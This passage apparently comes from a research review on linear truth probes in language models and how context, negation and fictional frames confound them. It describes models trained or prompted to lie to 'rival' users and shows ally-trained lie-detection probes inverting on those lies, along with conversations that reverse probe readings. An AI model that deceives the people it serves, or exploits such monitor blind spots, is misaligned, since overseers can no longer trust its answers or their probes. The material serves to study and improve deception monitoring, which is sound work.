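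Logistic regression does not avoid the problem, even though the first coordinate alone classifies every training item correctly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a maximum-margin probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the intended feature alone gives 100% accuracy. The proof starts from a clean probe that uses only the intended feature. If the correlated feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary, tilting the probe slightly towards it widens the margin, so the clean probe cannot be the optimum. In the worked example, true and false statements in agreeing contexts lie 1 apart along the first coordinate and about 2.24 apart along the direction (1, 2). A method that maximises the margin will therefore choose (1, 2), the same direction that difference-of-means finds.

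### The same problem with the word "not"

Researchers found a version of this confound earlier, in negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent both truth and something like close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". The two agree on plain statements about cities but differ on statements containing "not", because "Beijing is not in China" is false but still pairs two closely associated names. A probe trained only on the plain statements can pick up either feature or a mixture of both.

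They trained probes on statements together with their opposites, so that the unwanted feature correlated with truth in half the data and with falsehood in the rest. This improved average accuracy on other datasets. Adding "x is smaller than y" to a training set of "x is larger than y" helped even though most of the test statements had nothing to do with numbers. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements in the two number datasets separated in opposite directions, so a probe trained on one would have labeled true statements false and false statements true on the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction.

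In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that tracks it with the sign reversed for negated statements. Both directions give the same labels to affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those learns a blend of the two. Adding negated statements to the training data separates them.

Frames are harder to deal with than negation. An experimenter can cover negation by writing negated versions of the statements, but a text can set up a belief, a dream, a film or a cover story, often without an obvious marker. The transfer between fiction, belief and time suggests that the model handles different frames with a shared mechanism. If so, training a probe on conflicting examples from one kind of frame might protect it against the others, but this is a guess, since those experiments trained no truth probes.

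### What better training data can fix

Balanced training fixed the probe in the worked example because the activations had a separate direction for actual truth. Other activations may not have one.

Suppose the activations contain only framed truth and a tag that is 1 in conflicting contexts and 0 in agreeing ones. Together these determine actual truth: in an agreeing context it equals framed truth, and in a conflicting context it is the opposite. Logicians call this relation the exclusive-or. But no weighted sum of the two features can express it. Give framed truth the weight w and the tag the weight z. Actually true statements then score w in agreeing contexts and z in conflicting ones, while actually false statements score 0 and w + z. Four comparisons between a true and a false statement are possible:

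- w against 0, which comes out right only if w is positive
- z against w + z, which comes out right only if w is negative
- z against 0, which comes out right only if z is positive
- w against w + z, which comes out right only if z is negative

A linear probe with any weights gets half of the comparisons wrong (counting ties as half right), so its AUROC over equal numbers of all four kinds of statement is exactly 0.5. Better training data cannot change this. A non-linear probe could succeed, and so could a pair of linear probes if the tag determined which one to use. The tag would have to mark conflict, because a tag that marks only "this is somebody's belief" would also apply to correct beliefs.

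The model may also compute the exclusive-or and store the result along a new direction, which would make actual truth readable again. Models seem to do this more often than one would expect. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, an online post, describes linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B that could read the exclusive-or of two unrelated features, such as whether a statement began with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not". It is unclear how general this is. A commenter who tried something similar on another model got above 90% accuracy for each feature separately but at most 75% for their exclusive-or, which a probe for plain "or" would also get when predicting the exclusive-or.

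The problem is worse if the position the probe reads contains framed truth and no tag. An actually true statement in an agreeing context then produces the same activation as an actually false one in a conflicting context. No probe of any kind can separate identical activations, so the only remedy is to read a different token or layer. The value slot that Steele and colleagues describe has no belief–reality tag, so a probe confined to it would have this problem. A probe that reads the whole activation at the colour word would not, because the frame is readable there.

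A shared slot is neither necessary nor sufficient for the confound. In the worked example, the two truths have separate directions and share nothing, yet the probe still inverts. A model could also keep Anna's blue and the real red in one slot while strongly recording, along another direction, whether the statement is actually true. A probe trained on agreeing contexts could then work in conflicting ones too. This is an inference from the arithmetic above, and Steele and colleagues do not draw it. If it is right, evidence for a shared slot is a reason to suspect truth probes, but showing that one fails requires training it where the labels agree and testing it where they differ.

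### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu did this with a small game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters. The letters and their meanings are redrawn on every trial, so the model cannot succeed by tying one letter to one answer.

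Each trial in the game has four labels. In the example below, the bit is 1, and the code is K for 1 and L for 0.

| Label | What it records | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | the answer that the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | which letter the model should print: 0 for the one earlier in the alphabet, 1 for the later one | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
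| Emitted | the answer the model actually gives, translated back into a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The prescribed answer is the one the request calls for, and it differs from framed truth in that no character has to believe it. But like framed truth, it agrees with actual truth on every ally trial and contradicts it on every rival trial, so the same argument about labels applies.

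The probes are logistic regressions on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. One probe is trained to predict the secret bit on ally trials only, and another on ally and rival trials together, which Jayabahu calls mixed fitting. Both are then tested on held-out rival trials.

When a probe is trained on ally trials, its AUROC for the secret bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer, both measured on rival trials, must add up to one. The two labels are identical on ally trials, so training on either gives the same probe. They are opposite on rival trials, so switching labels swaps the positive and negative classes. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials is therefore also a detector of the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. The measured values add up to one at every layer of every model, apart from rounding error, which is a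 check on the code more than a finding.

### The truth was still readable

The main experiment used Google's Gemma-2-9B. The model learned to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals through reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs, and by the end of training it answered every rival falsely. The probe trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs, while the mixed-fit probe scored 1.000 on the same activations. Similar gaps appeared in other models, and in models that lied when prompted to.

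| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded for lying | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to lie | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
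| Mistral-7B, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The inversion develops late in the network. In Gemma, the ally-trained probe still worked on rivals at layer 16 of 42. In one training run, its score on rivals had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 and to 0.008 by layer 27. The worked example suggests that this may happen because the bit itself is the stronger signal in the middle layers, but the model's answer becomes stronger towards the end, as the model prepares to give it.

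The mixed-fit result also suggests that the activations contain more than the prescribed answer and the user's role. The secret bit is the exclusive-or of those two features, so a linear probe with access to them alone could not fit the labels on both kinds of trial. The evidence is incomplete, because Jayabahu did not keep the mixed-fit probes' scores on held-out ally trials. A probe that merely reversed the prescribed answer would also rank the rival trials perfectly, and it would fail on allies. But it would point in the opposite direction to the ally-trained probe, giving a cosine of −1 (identical directions have a cosine of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). In the four reward-trained models for which the paper gives this comparison, the cosine between the mixed-fit and ally-trained probes at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. The two probes had found different but related directions,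 as in the worked example, where the cosine between (1, 2) and (1, 0) is 0.45.

Jayabahu acknowledges that the comparison changes two things. The mixed-fit probe learned from labelled rival trials, and it had about 700 training examples, against roughly 350 for the ally-trained probe. No experiment trained both on the same number of examples. The larger training set is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since a shortage of data tends to push a probe towards 0.5, not towards a near-perfect reversal. Ally-trained probes also reached 1.000 at earlier layers in the inverting models that the paper plots layer by layer. The labelled rival trials matter more in practice, because someone monitoring a model they have not yet caught lying may have none.

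The mixed-fit direction measured truth better than the ally-trained direction but had less effect on the model's answers. Jayabahu pushed the activations of the instructed Gemma model along each direction at layer 32. On rival trials where the bit was 1, the ally-trained direction moved the rate of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the mixed-fit direction moved it only between 37% and 52%. This fits the idea that the ally-trained direction partly encodes the answer the model is about to give, although pushing every trial the same way could also bias the model towards answering 1.

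### Models whose probes did not invert

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in the last two rows of the table, each gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. Splitting the answers by the bit shows that Llama always said 1, so it was "truthful" on every trial where the bit was 1 and on none where it was 0. Mistral always said 0. Because the bit is random, either policy produces false answers about 50% of the time, which looks like a half-learned version of the intended behaviour.

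The training labels were just as ambiguous for these models as for the others, yet their ally-trained probes stayed well above chance, at 0.815 and 0.969. The most likely explanation is that a model with a fixed answer for rivals never works out the opposite of the bit, so its activations on rival trials contain no strong signal for the prescribed answer to mislead the probe. In the worked example, this would mean a small b in conflicting contexts. The Llama model that inverted and the one that didn't had the same base model and task, and differed only in training step size and batch size.

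How often a model lies does not by itself predict the inversion. A Mistral model prompted to lie answered every rival falsely and still gave a reading of 0.970, but it told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it was hardly distinguishing between them. In the main comparisons, every configuration that told at least 98% of allies the truth and lied to at least 99% of rivals gave a reading of 0.056 or lower.

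The change can also be sudden. Jayabahu followed three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler version of the game in which the model answers with the digit itself. The ally-trained probe read the truth perfectly on rival trials until the model was lying to more than 90% of rivals, then collapsed as the rate approached 100%. In one run the reading fell from 1.000 to 0.000 while the lying rate rose by about six percentage points. Anyone who had validated the probe midway through training, even on real lies, would have had good reason to trust it.

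### Reading the truth or copying the prompt

Jayabahu says the study's most serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit. A mixed-fit probe that scores 1.000 might be reading that digit, copied from the prompt, rather than anything the model concluded. In Gemma, the bit was readable by layer 4, early enough to make copying plausible.

A second task therefore made the model work out the bit. One prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more than", and either queue can be longer, so the bit is the exclusive-or of which queue is longer and whether the rule says "fewer" or "more". In a Gemma model prompted to lie, probes could read both ingredients perfectly at layers 8 and 16, but a mixed-fit probe for the bit itself scored 0.442 and 0.530, close to chance. As in the situation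 described earlier, the ingredients of the truth were present but no direction carried the truth. By layer 24 the probe scored 1.000 in one run. The model had apparently computed the bit between layers 16 and 24, since a copied digit would have been readable much sooner.

The same task produced the confound without any lies. When all the training prompts used "more than", the bit was 1 exactly when the first queue was longer, so a probe could learn either property. The probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 on prompts with the rule reversed, but 0.939 at layer 28, presumably because the bit had become a strong signal by then.

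The large reversal has appeared only when the prompt states the bit. When the model had to infer the bit, ally-trained probes fell to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen2.5-14B at their lowest reported points, which is below chance but far from zero. These models also played the game badly, giving allies the right answer 73% and 86% of the time and lying to rivals on only 55% and 64% of trials. Three attempts to train a model by reward to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed. The experiments show that a truth probe can invert while the stated fact remains readable, but not how often this happens when the model has to infer the fact itself.

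### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare how well truth can be read under different prompts, or before and after some training, by fitting a new probe in each condition. If the data used to fit the probes don't separate the two properties, each probe can track a different mixture of them, and researchers can then mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model.

Jayabahu measured this by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to lie to rivals. New probes fitted to the ally trials under each instruction scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals. A single probe, fitted under one reference instruction and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 under the other 14, so the truth was still readable even where the new probes scored low. The gap was widest under one instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same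 trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so no test on ally trials could have shown which to trust.

Differences in behaviour do not explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals at almost identical rates, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across all 12 pairs of instructions with similar rates of lying, the refitted probes' scores differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's scores differed by a median of 0.025 across the 10 pairs where it had scores for both instructions.

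A frozen probe applies the same measurement to every task, but it may not measure the right thing. A mixed-fit probe trained on Gemma with the stated bit scored as low as 0.282 when applied unchanged to the inferred bit, although new probes trained on that task reached 1.000. Training on both allies and rivals did not produce a direction that tracked truth across two versions of one game. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted scores before concluding that a model's representation has changed.

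## Probes trained on labelled facts, tested in contexts that say otherwise

In Jayabahu's game, the model had a reason to answer falsely. Framed truth and actual truth can also differ in ordinary text without any lying, because earlier sentences may assert something false, imply it, or invent a world in which it holds. Most truth probes are trained on standalone statements, but a monitor has to score statements that follow other text. Several teams have therefore trained probes on labelled facts and then changed the text before the test statement.

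### Premises and hypotheses

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues paired sentences so that one, the *premise*, bears on the truth of the other, the *hypothesis*. In one dataset, the premise describes a picture that the model can't see, such as one of four children playing in water, and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet. In another, based on school science questions, the premises are relevant facts, such as that fog consists of water droplets, and the hypothesis is one of the possible answers. In the prompt, the researchers present each premise as either correct or incorrect.

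The team trained probes on hypotheses without any premise, then added premises and measured how the scores changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The *premise effect* is the change that results from adding a relevant premise and calling it correct. They used it as the unit for four kinds of consistency error:

- **Nonsense:** replacing the premise's letters with random ones should leave the score where it was without a premise. Any change is an error.
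- **Irrelevance:** an unrelated premise should not change the score either.
- **Assertion:** if the model takes the prompt at its word, a supporting premise should stop supporting the hypothesis once the prompt calls it incorrect. Any support that remains is an error.
- **Own knowledge:** if the model relies on its own view of the premise, calling it incorrect should make no difference. Any difference is an error.

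No probe can satisfy both the assertion rule and the own-knowledge rule. Comparing a probe's errors under each rule indicates whether its scores depend more on what the text asserts or on what the model learned in training.

The table gives results for logistic regression probes, each at its most accurate layer (between layers 15 and 23). Hypotheses without a premise scored 0.50 on average. The last two columns are multiples of the premise effect, so 1 means the useless premise moved the score as much as the relevant one.

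| Data and model | Supported hypothesis, premise correct / incorrect | Contradicted hypothesis, premise correct / incorrect | Random letters | Unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Llama-2-7B | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.24 / 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science, Llama-2-13B | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.40 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Pictures, Llama-2-7B | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pictures, Llama-2-13B | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.14 / 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

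Relevant premises moved the scores in the right direction, although the probes were trained without any. A truth probe should respond this way, because the description is the only evidence about what the picture shows.

The probes' response to the word "incorrect" is harder to justify. A model that knows what fog consists of could reasonably ignore a prompt that contradicts this, but it has no independent knowledge of a picture it hasn't seen. Yet "incorrect" removed much of the support in the science data and almost none in the picture data. In Llama-2-7B, it even raised the score of supported hypotheses about pictures. These probes seem to respond more to what a premise mentions than to whether it is presented as true. Simple association between words such as "water" and "wet" could explain this, and so could a representation that stores a description's content but not whether the description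 is marked as correct.

Training on hypotheses with premises made the scores more decisive but didn't solve the problem. In the 13-billion-parameter model, supported hypotheses about pictures then scored 0.96 after a correct description and 0.88 after an incorrect one. The training prompts had called every premise correct, so they included no examples of a premise that was mentioned but not endorsed.

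The effects of nonsense and irrelevant premises are large, but they are measured as absolute changes, so they may reflect scatter in both directions rather than a consistent push towards "true" or "false". Part of the change may also come from adding any line to the prompt. Training with premises reduced these errors to between about 0.5 and 0.75 at the most accurate layers. Even so, a monitor whose scores move this much after a line of random letters would be hard to trust on a single statement.

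Choosing a different layer doesn't avoid the influence of context. At layer 9 of Llama-2-13B, a supporting science premise raised the average score only from 0.49 to 0.56, but the probe's accuracy there was 63%, compared with 93% at layer 17. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was both accurate and insensitive to premises. They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B, and found that whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise mattered more in the later layers of the tuned version. Instruction tuning may therefore make a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they contradict its own knowledge.

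The team then tested whether a premise's position along the truth direction affects what comes later. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they pushed the activations of affirmed science premises towards "false" and measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Scores for supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and scores for contradicted ones rose. The direction therefore helps carry information from one sentence to the next. This result doesn't show whether the direction carries actual truth or framed truth, because the model would use either to work out what follows from a premise.

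Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked whether context rotates the truth direction. They told four models to write a completion that supported or refuted a statement, then subtracted the false completion's activation from the true one's. They did this with and without relevant context and measured the angle between the two differences. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and fell sharply in the middle layers, but it never reached zero. Context that contradicted what a model had learned produced a larger angle than context that agreed with it.

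The wide angles in early layers may have little to do with context. Poulis and colleagues found that early probes mostly detect whether a sentence contains a negation, and that a general truth direction becomes dominant only by the middle layers. The angles also don't depend on which completion is true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both differences and leave the angle between them unchanged. They show that context changes how a model represents supporting and refuting a statement, which may or may not be a change in how it represents truth.

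### Opposite day

A wrong reading is easier to identify when the context reverses how a probe ranks true and false answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, half with the factual answer "yes" and half with "no". Some were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, while others concerned the topic of a particular conversation.

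Each question appeared once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and a logistic regression probe scored the activation at the answer token. This gives a score for both answers, whichever one the model would choose. The team trained the probe on generic questions and summarised its scores on other questions as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

Here φ is the probe's linear score for an answer to question q, and the sum runs over all the questions in a set. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question contributes 5 to the margin. If later text changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3. A negative total means the probe scores the non-factual answers higher on average.

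The first test was a short conversation in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. Two examples follow, and in one the assistant says that all Fortune 500 companies have their headquarters in Antarctica. A probe trained on questions with no earlier conversation separated true and false answers cleanly at the start. Its margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

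The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy on general facts falling from 99% to 11.8%. Lampinen and colleagues concluded that the probe might be tracking which answer the model treats as appropriate. The appropriate answer is normally the factual one, because companies train chat models to answer factually, but on opposite day it is the false one.

They then refitted the probe on generic questions with and without the opposite-day conversation, labelling the factual answer as positive in both cases. They used this probe in the rest of their main experiments. The remedy is the same as Jayabahu's mixed fitting and Marks and Tegmark's use of negated statements.

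### Conversations that reverse the reading

The refitted probe still reversed in longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a chatbot is conscious. In another, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma did not write either conversation. The researchers inserted the scripts as though the conversations had taken place and tested the model at successive points.

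Generic facts kept a clearly positive margin throughout. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the margin started positive and became negative, so the probe now favoured the non-factual answers. The model's answers show the same contrast between topics:

| Questions | Accuracy with no context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
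| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakras result is the more persuasive of the two because the claims in that conversation are easier to call false. Whether a language model has subjective experience is disputed, so the "factual" label on some questions about consciousness rests on a judgement. The reversal was also fairly stable across the layers where a probe could detect factuality.

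When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the margin changed in much the same way as when they replayed someone else's script. In another script, where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. They interpret this swing as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge. This is plausible because the model's knowledge should not change with the speaker.

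An added exchange at the end of the chakras conversation supports the same reading. In it, the user says the assistant has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the assistant criticises them. The margin on chakras questions then moved substantially back towards the factual answers but stayed negative. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic facts shrank. The model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a change in a probe's scores need not mean a change in behaviour.

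Training on opposite day most likely failed to protect the probe because nobody in an opposite-day conversation believes the wrong answers, which the assistant gives only because it was instructed to. In the chakras conversation, the assistant's role includes believing the false claims. Refitting removed a signal for what the request calls for but could have left one for framed truth. This explanation is an inference, and the experiments do not fully separate framed truth from the answer the model is about to give. After the chakras conversation, the model answered every chakras question as its role would, so a probe tracking either one would give the same scores.

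The reversal also affected steering. The team fitted another direction at the token before the answer. In simple contexts, steering along this direction pushed the model towards answering "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made the model more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked roughly as intended.

Model size seems to matter. Gemma 3 12B showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. Size itself may not be the cause, since the small model may make less use of a long conversation. But the comparison gives no reason to expect scale alone to fix the problem.

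The main limitation is the small number of conversations, since each needs its own set of questions. The probe also reads activations after the answer has appeared, so these experiments can't show whether the direction it uses causes the model's answers. Asking the questions may also change the role the model is playing.

### Stories that present themselves as stories

The conversations had much more effect than explicit fiction. In Lampinen and colleagues' fiction tests, the user asks for a story, the assistant writes one, and the user then asks a question. After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin on related questions hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a larger effect than the first, perhaps because the character shared Gemma's name.

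This counts against the simplest form of the confound, in which a model stores fictional and real values in one format, so a probe reads whichever value the recent text supplied. If that were so, a story about people living in the sun should raise the score of the claim that people live there, much as the chakras conversation raised the scores of the claims made in it. But the probe mostly scored the factual answers higher, even though the stories contained many false values.

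The probe could still be following the *active* frame. A user put the questions to an assistant after the story had ended, so the model could treat them as questions about the real world. Steele and colleagues found that models default to reality when a question specifies no other frame. In the chakras conversation, by contrast, the assistant was still in its role when it received the question. A more direct test would compare "In the story, do people live inside the sun?" with the same question about reality and check whether the probe ranks the answers differently. Lampinen and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

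In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) offer another reason why a probe might handle familiar fiction. They compared two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false in the real world. *Fictional* statements concern things the models have probably read about, such as Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in a well-known cartoon. *Synthetic* statements use invented names that should not occur in the training data, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates.

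Across sixteen models and three subjects (cities, medicine and word meanings), activations for fictional statements were separate from those for ordinary true and false statements. Activations for synthetic statements were much closer to the ordinary ones. Differences in spelling patterns did not explain the separation well, so the models seem to represent familiar fiction differently, in a way a probe could use. However, the distances were measured over the whole activation, so they do not show how fictional statements are arranged along a truth direction.

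The team also tested how a probe's boundary moves when its training labels change. They trained one probe with only real truths labelled "true" and others with synthetic or fictional statements added to that class. They then counted *retractions*, real truths that the original probe accepted and the retrained one rejected. For word meanings, adding synthetic statements led to retractions of 32.7% of all true test statements, compared with 4.1% for fictional statements and 2.6% for random vectors. Retractions were much rarer for medicine (4.5% with synthetic statements and 0.6% with fictional ones) and cities (2.1% and 0.4%).

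These percentages come from changing the labels, not the text before a statement, so they do not measure the effect of reading fiction. In a separate test, the researchers put 100 fictional or synthetic statements in the prompt and asked the model itself whether a factually true statement was correct. The model newly rejected 26.1% of all the true city statements after fictional statements and 36.3% after synthetic ones. It had initially accepted only about 61% of them, so it abandoned roughly four in ten of its correct judgements after fiction and six in ten after synthetic text.

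The difference was smaller in the other two subjects. The prompting test used no probe and had no control with 100 ordinary facts, so some of the retractions may come from the length of the list and not from the statements being fictional. Dies and colleagues show that models distinguish familiar fiction from fact, but they do not show that a truth probe keeps its ranking when a story becomes the active frame.

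### When the model repeats its own answer

Lampinen's conversations changed what the model would answer, so its answers and the probe's ranking changed together. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, examined cases where the answer stayed the same. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 short trivia questions, and Tran trained a logistic regression probe to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The probe's input was the last layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Tran then froze the probe and applied it to the model's answers after a follow-up message from the user.

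Some follow-ups only asked again or agreed with the model. Others supplied the correct answer or a plausible wrong one. Asking again corrected none of the wrong answers, but the probe's score rose for almost all of them. The average rise was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was just as large when the second answer was identical to the first, so the probe was not responding to better wording.

The score also rose when the model adopted a correct answer from the user and fell when the user talked it out of one. Tran concludes that on this model the probe tracks whether an answer persists more than whether it is true. The probe's AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones fell from 0.848 to 0.649 after the user argued for wrong answers. Asking the model whether its own answer was true held up better, with an AUROC of 0.852 before and 0.862 after.

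The evidence is weaker outside this model. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset that Tran counted as independent, the score rose on answers that stayed wrong. But those probes had trained on the same questions. A probe that fits its training answers too closely gives the wrong ones scores so low that almost any later change raises them. When Tran scored questions that the probe had not seen, the score still rose in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.32, and by less in Llama-3-8B. The rise disappeared or reversed in Mistral-7B and Phi-4, was near zero in Qwen2-7B, and depended on the follow-up message in Qwen2.5-14B. These analyses were also exploratory. Tran had registered two other hypotheses in advance, and neither met its criteria.

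Framed truth doesn't explain the Qwen result particularly well. If a statement counted as true in the conversation simply because the assistant had adopted it, the score should rise for wrong answers that the user persuaded the model to accept. Instead, it fell when the model gave up a correct answer. The rise also doesn't simply reflect how readily the model repeats itself, because changes in an answer's likelihood were only weakly related to changes in its score. The result shows that a conversation can distort a probe's readings without making them follow anyone's perspective.

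Tran also cites Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger, who found that when two language models talk, one model's assertion can shift the other's linear representation of whether a proposition is true. This finding is closer to the effect of framed truth, since the assertion supplies a new perspective.

### Why truth might depend on the company a statement keeps

Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation of truth directions, the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, depends on true statements appearing near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. Their evidence for this pattern in natural text is modest. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, about 2% of the events with a definite label were "certainly false". Two events from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But the label marks events reported as not having happened, so it would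 apply to the resignation in a reliable report that a minister did not resign. The figure therefore measures how much denials cluster more than how much falsehoods do.

The artificial experiment is more informative. Each training text contained two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct, and otherwise the generator drew both at random. The first pair therefore indicates whether to trust the second. With a very large number of possible attributes, knowing whether the text is truthful reduces the average cost of predicting the last attribute by

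H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

This is 1 bit if half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are. A one-layer model still developed a linear truth signal when 99% of the texts were true. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500.

The mechanism compares the text with what the model has memorised. In a simplified version, the subject "France" adds *Paris* and subtracts *France*, while the attribute "Paris" adds *France* and subtracts *Paris*, so the four contributions cancel. If the text pairs France with Rome, the subject still adds *Paris* and subtracts *France*, but the attribute now adds *Italy* and subtracts *Rome*, so nothing cancels. A normalisation step then rescales the activation to a fixed length. After a true pair, the activation contains little besides the signal for the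 next correct attribute, so rescaling amplifies that signal and makes the model more confident. Rescaling also makes true and false texts linearly separable.

Ravfogel and colleagues found related behaviour in Llama-3-8B. After two true sentences about which languages people speak, the model was about 4.5 times as likely to give the correct word in a new sentence as it was after two false ones. Adding the average difference between true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even when the earlier sentences were false. These results fit the idea that the truth direction carries an estimate of how reliable the current text is.

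Such an estimate depends on context, but it differs from framed truth. The false attributes in the artificial texts were random, so no speaker held a consistent set of mistaken beliefs. A model trained on these texts can learn that a text is unreliable, but not that a particular falsehood holds within it. On this account, false context should lower the model's confidence in correct answers, but it doesn't obviously follow that a probe will rank the false answers higher.

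Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, give speakers a larger role. They suggest that a model learns to group the sources of its training text into *personas*, clusters of speakers with similar habits. Health agencies and encyclopaedias might share a truthful persona, while conspiracy-theory sites share an untruthful one. The model infers the persona from the context and continues the text as that persona would.

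They first looked for signs of this in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A linear probe applied only to the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%. Human judges rated 32% of Alpaca's answers truthful before further training, 58% after training on truthful answers to unrelated questions, and 7% after training on untruthful ones. These changes suggest that the training altered a general tendency and did not just add facts.

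To control where the tendency came from, the team trained small models on arithmetic from several named speakers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. In one version, some speakers nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In another, each speaker was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of speakers was truthful in general.

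When the speakers formed clear groups, the model predicted true answers from a truthful speaker and false answers from an untruthful one, even for an operator it had never seen that speaker use. Without clear groups, this pattern broke down. The model even predicted false answers from the most truthful speaker, whose closest match among the speakers it had learned well used the false meaning of that operator. Probes that predicted whether the model would answer truthfully also worked better when the groups existed.

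A final test bears more directly on the value slot and router. Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to read the true answer and another to read the false answer, just before the model answered. For an untruthful speaker, the probes read the true answer with about 93% accuracy and the false answer with 96%. For a truthful speaker, the figures were 100% and 79%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only about 25% to 48%. The model had apparently worked out both answers and then selected one to suit the speaker. This resembles the selection between frames that Steele and colleagues describe, although the model had four layers and a special token named the speaker.

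Neither account fully explains the reversals in Lampinen's conversations. If the model had inferred a generally unreliable text or an untruthful persona, the scores for generic facts should have worsened along with those for chakras. They mostly didn't, and the model still answered 95% of general questions correctly. The results would fit better with a model that tracks what a speaker believes about each topic, because someone can believe in chakras and still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum. In Joshi's artificial experiments, only the individual speakers can differ by topic in this way, not the two broad personas. Neither set of artificial experiments ran the direct test, which would be to train a truth probe on one speaker's statements and apply it to a speaker with different beliefs.

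## Contrast-consistent search and the opinions of a named speaker

The probes described so far learned from labels, which record what the experimenter takes to be true. That becomes a problem if a model represents a fact its builders don't know, or if some labels are wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected few other features in a language model to be consistent in this way.

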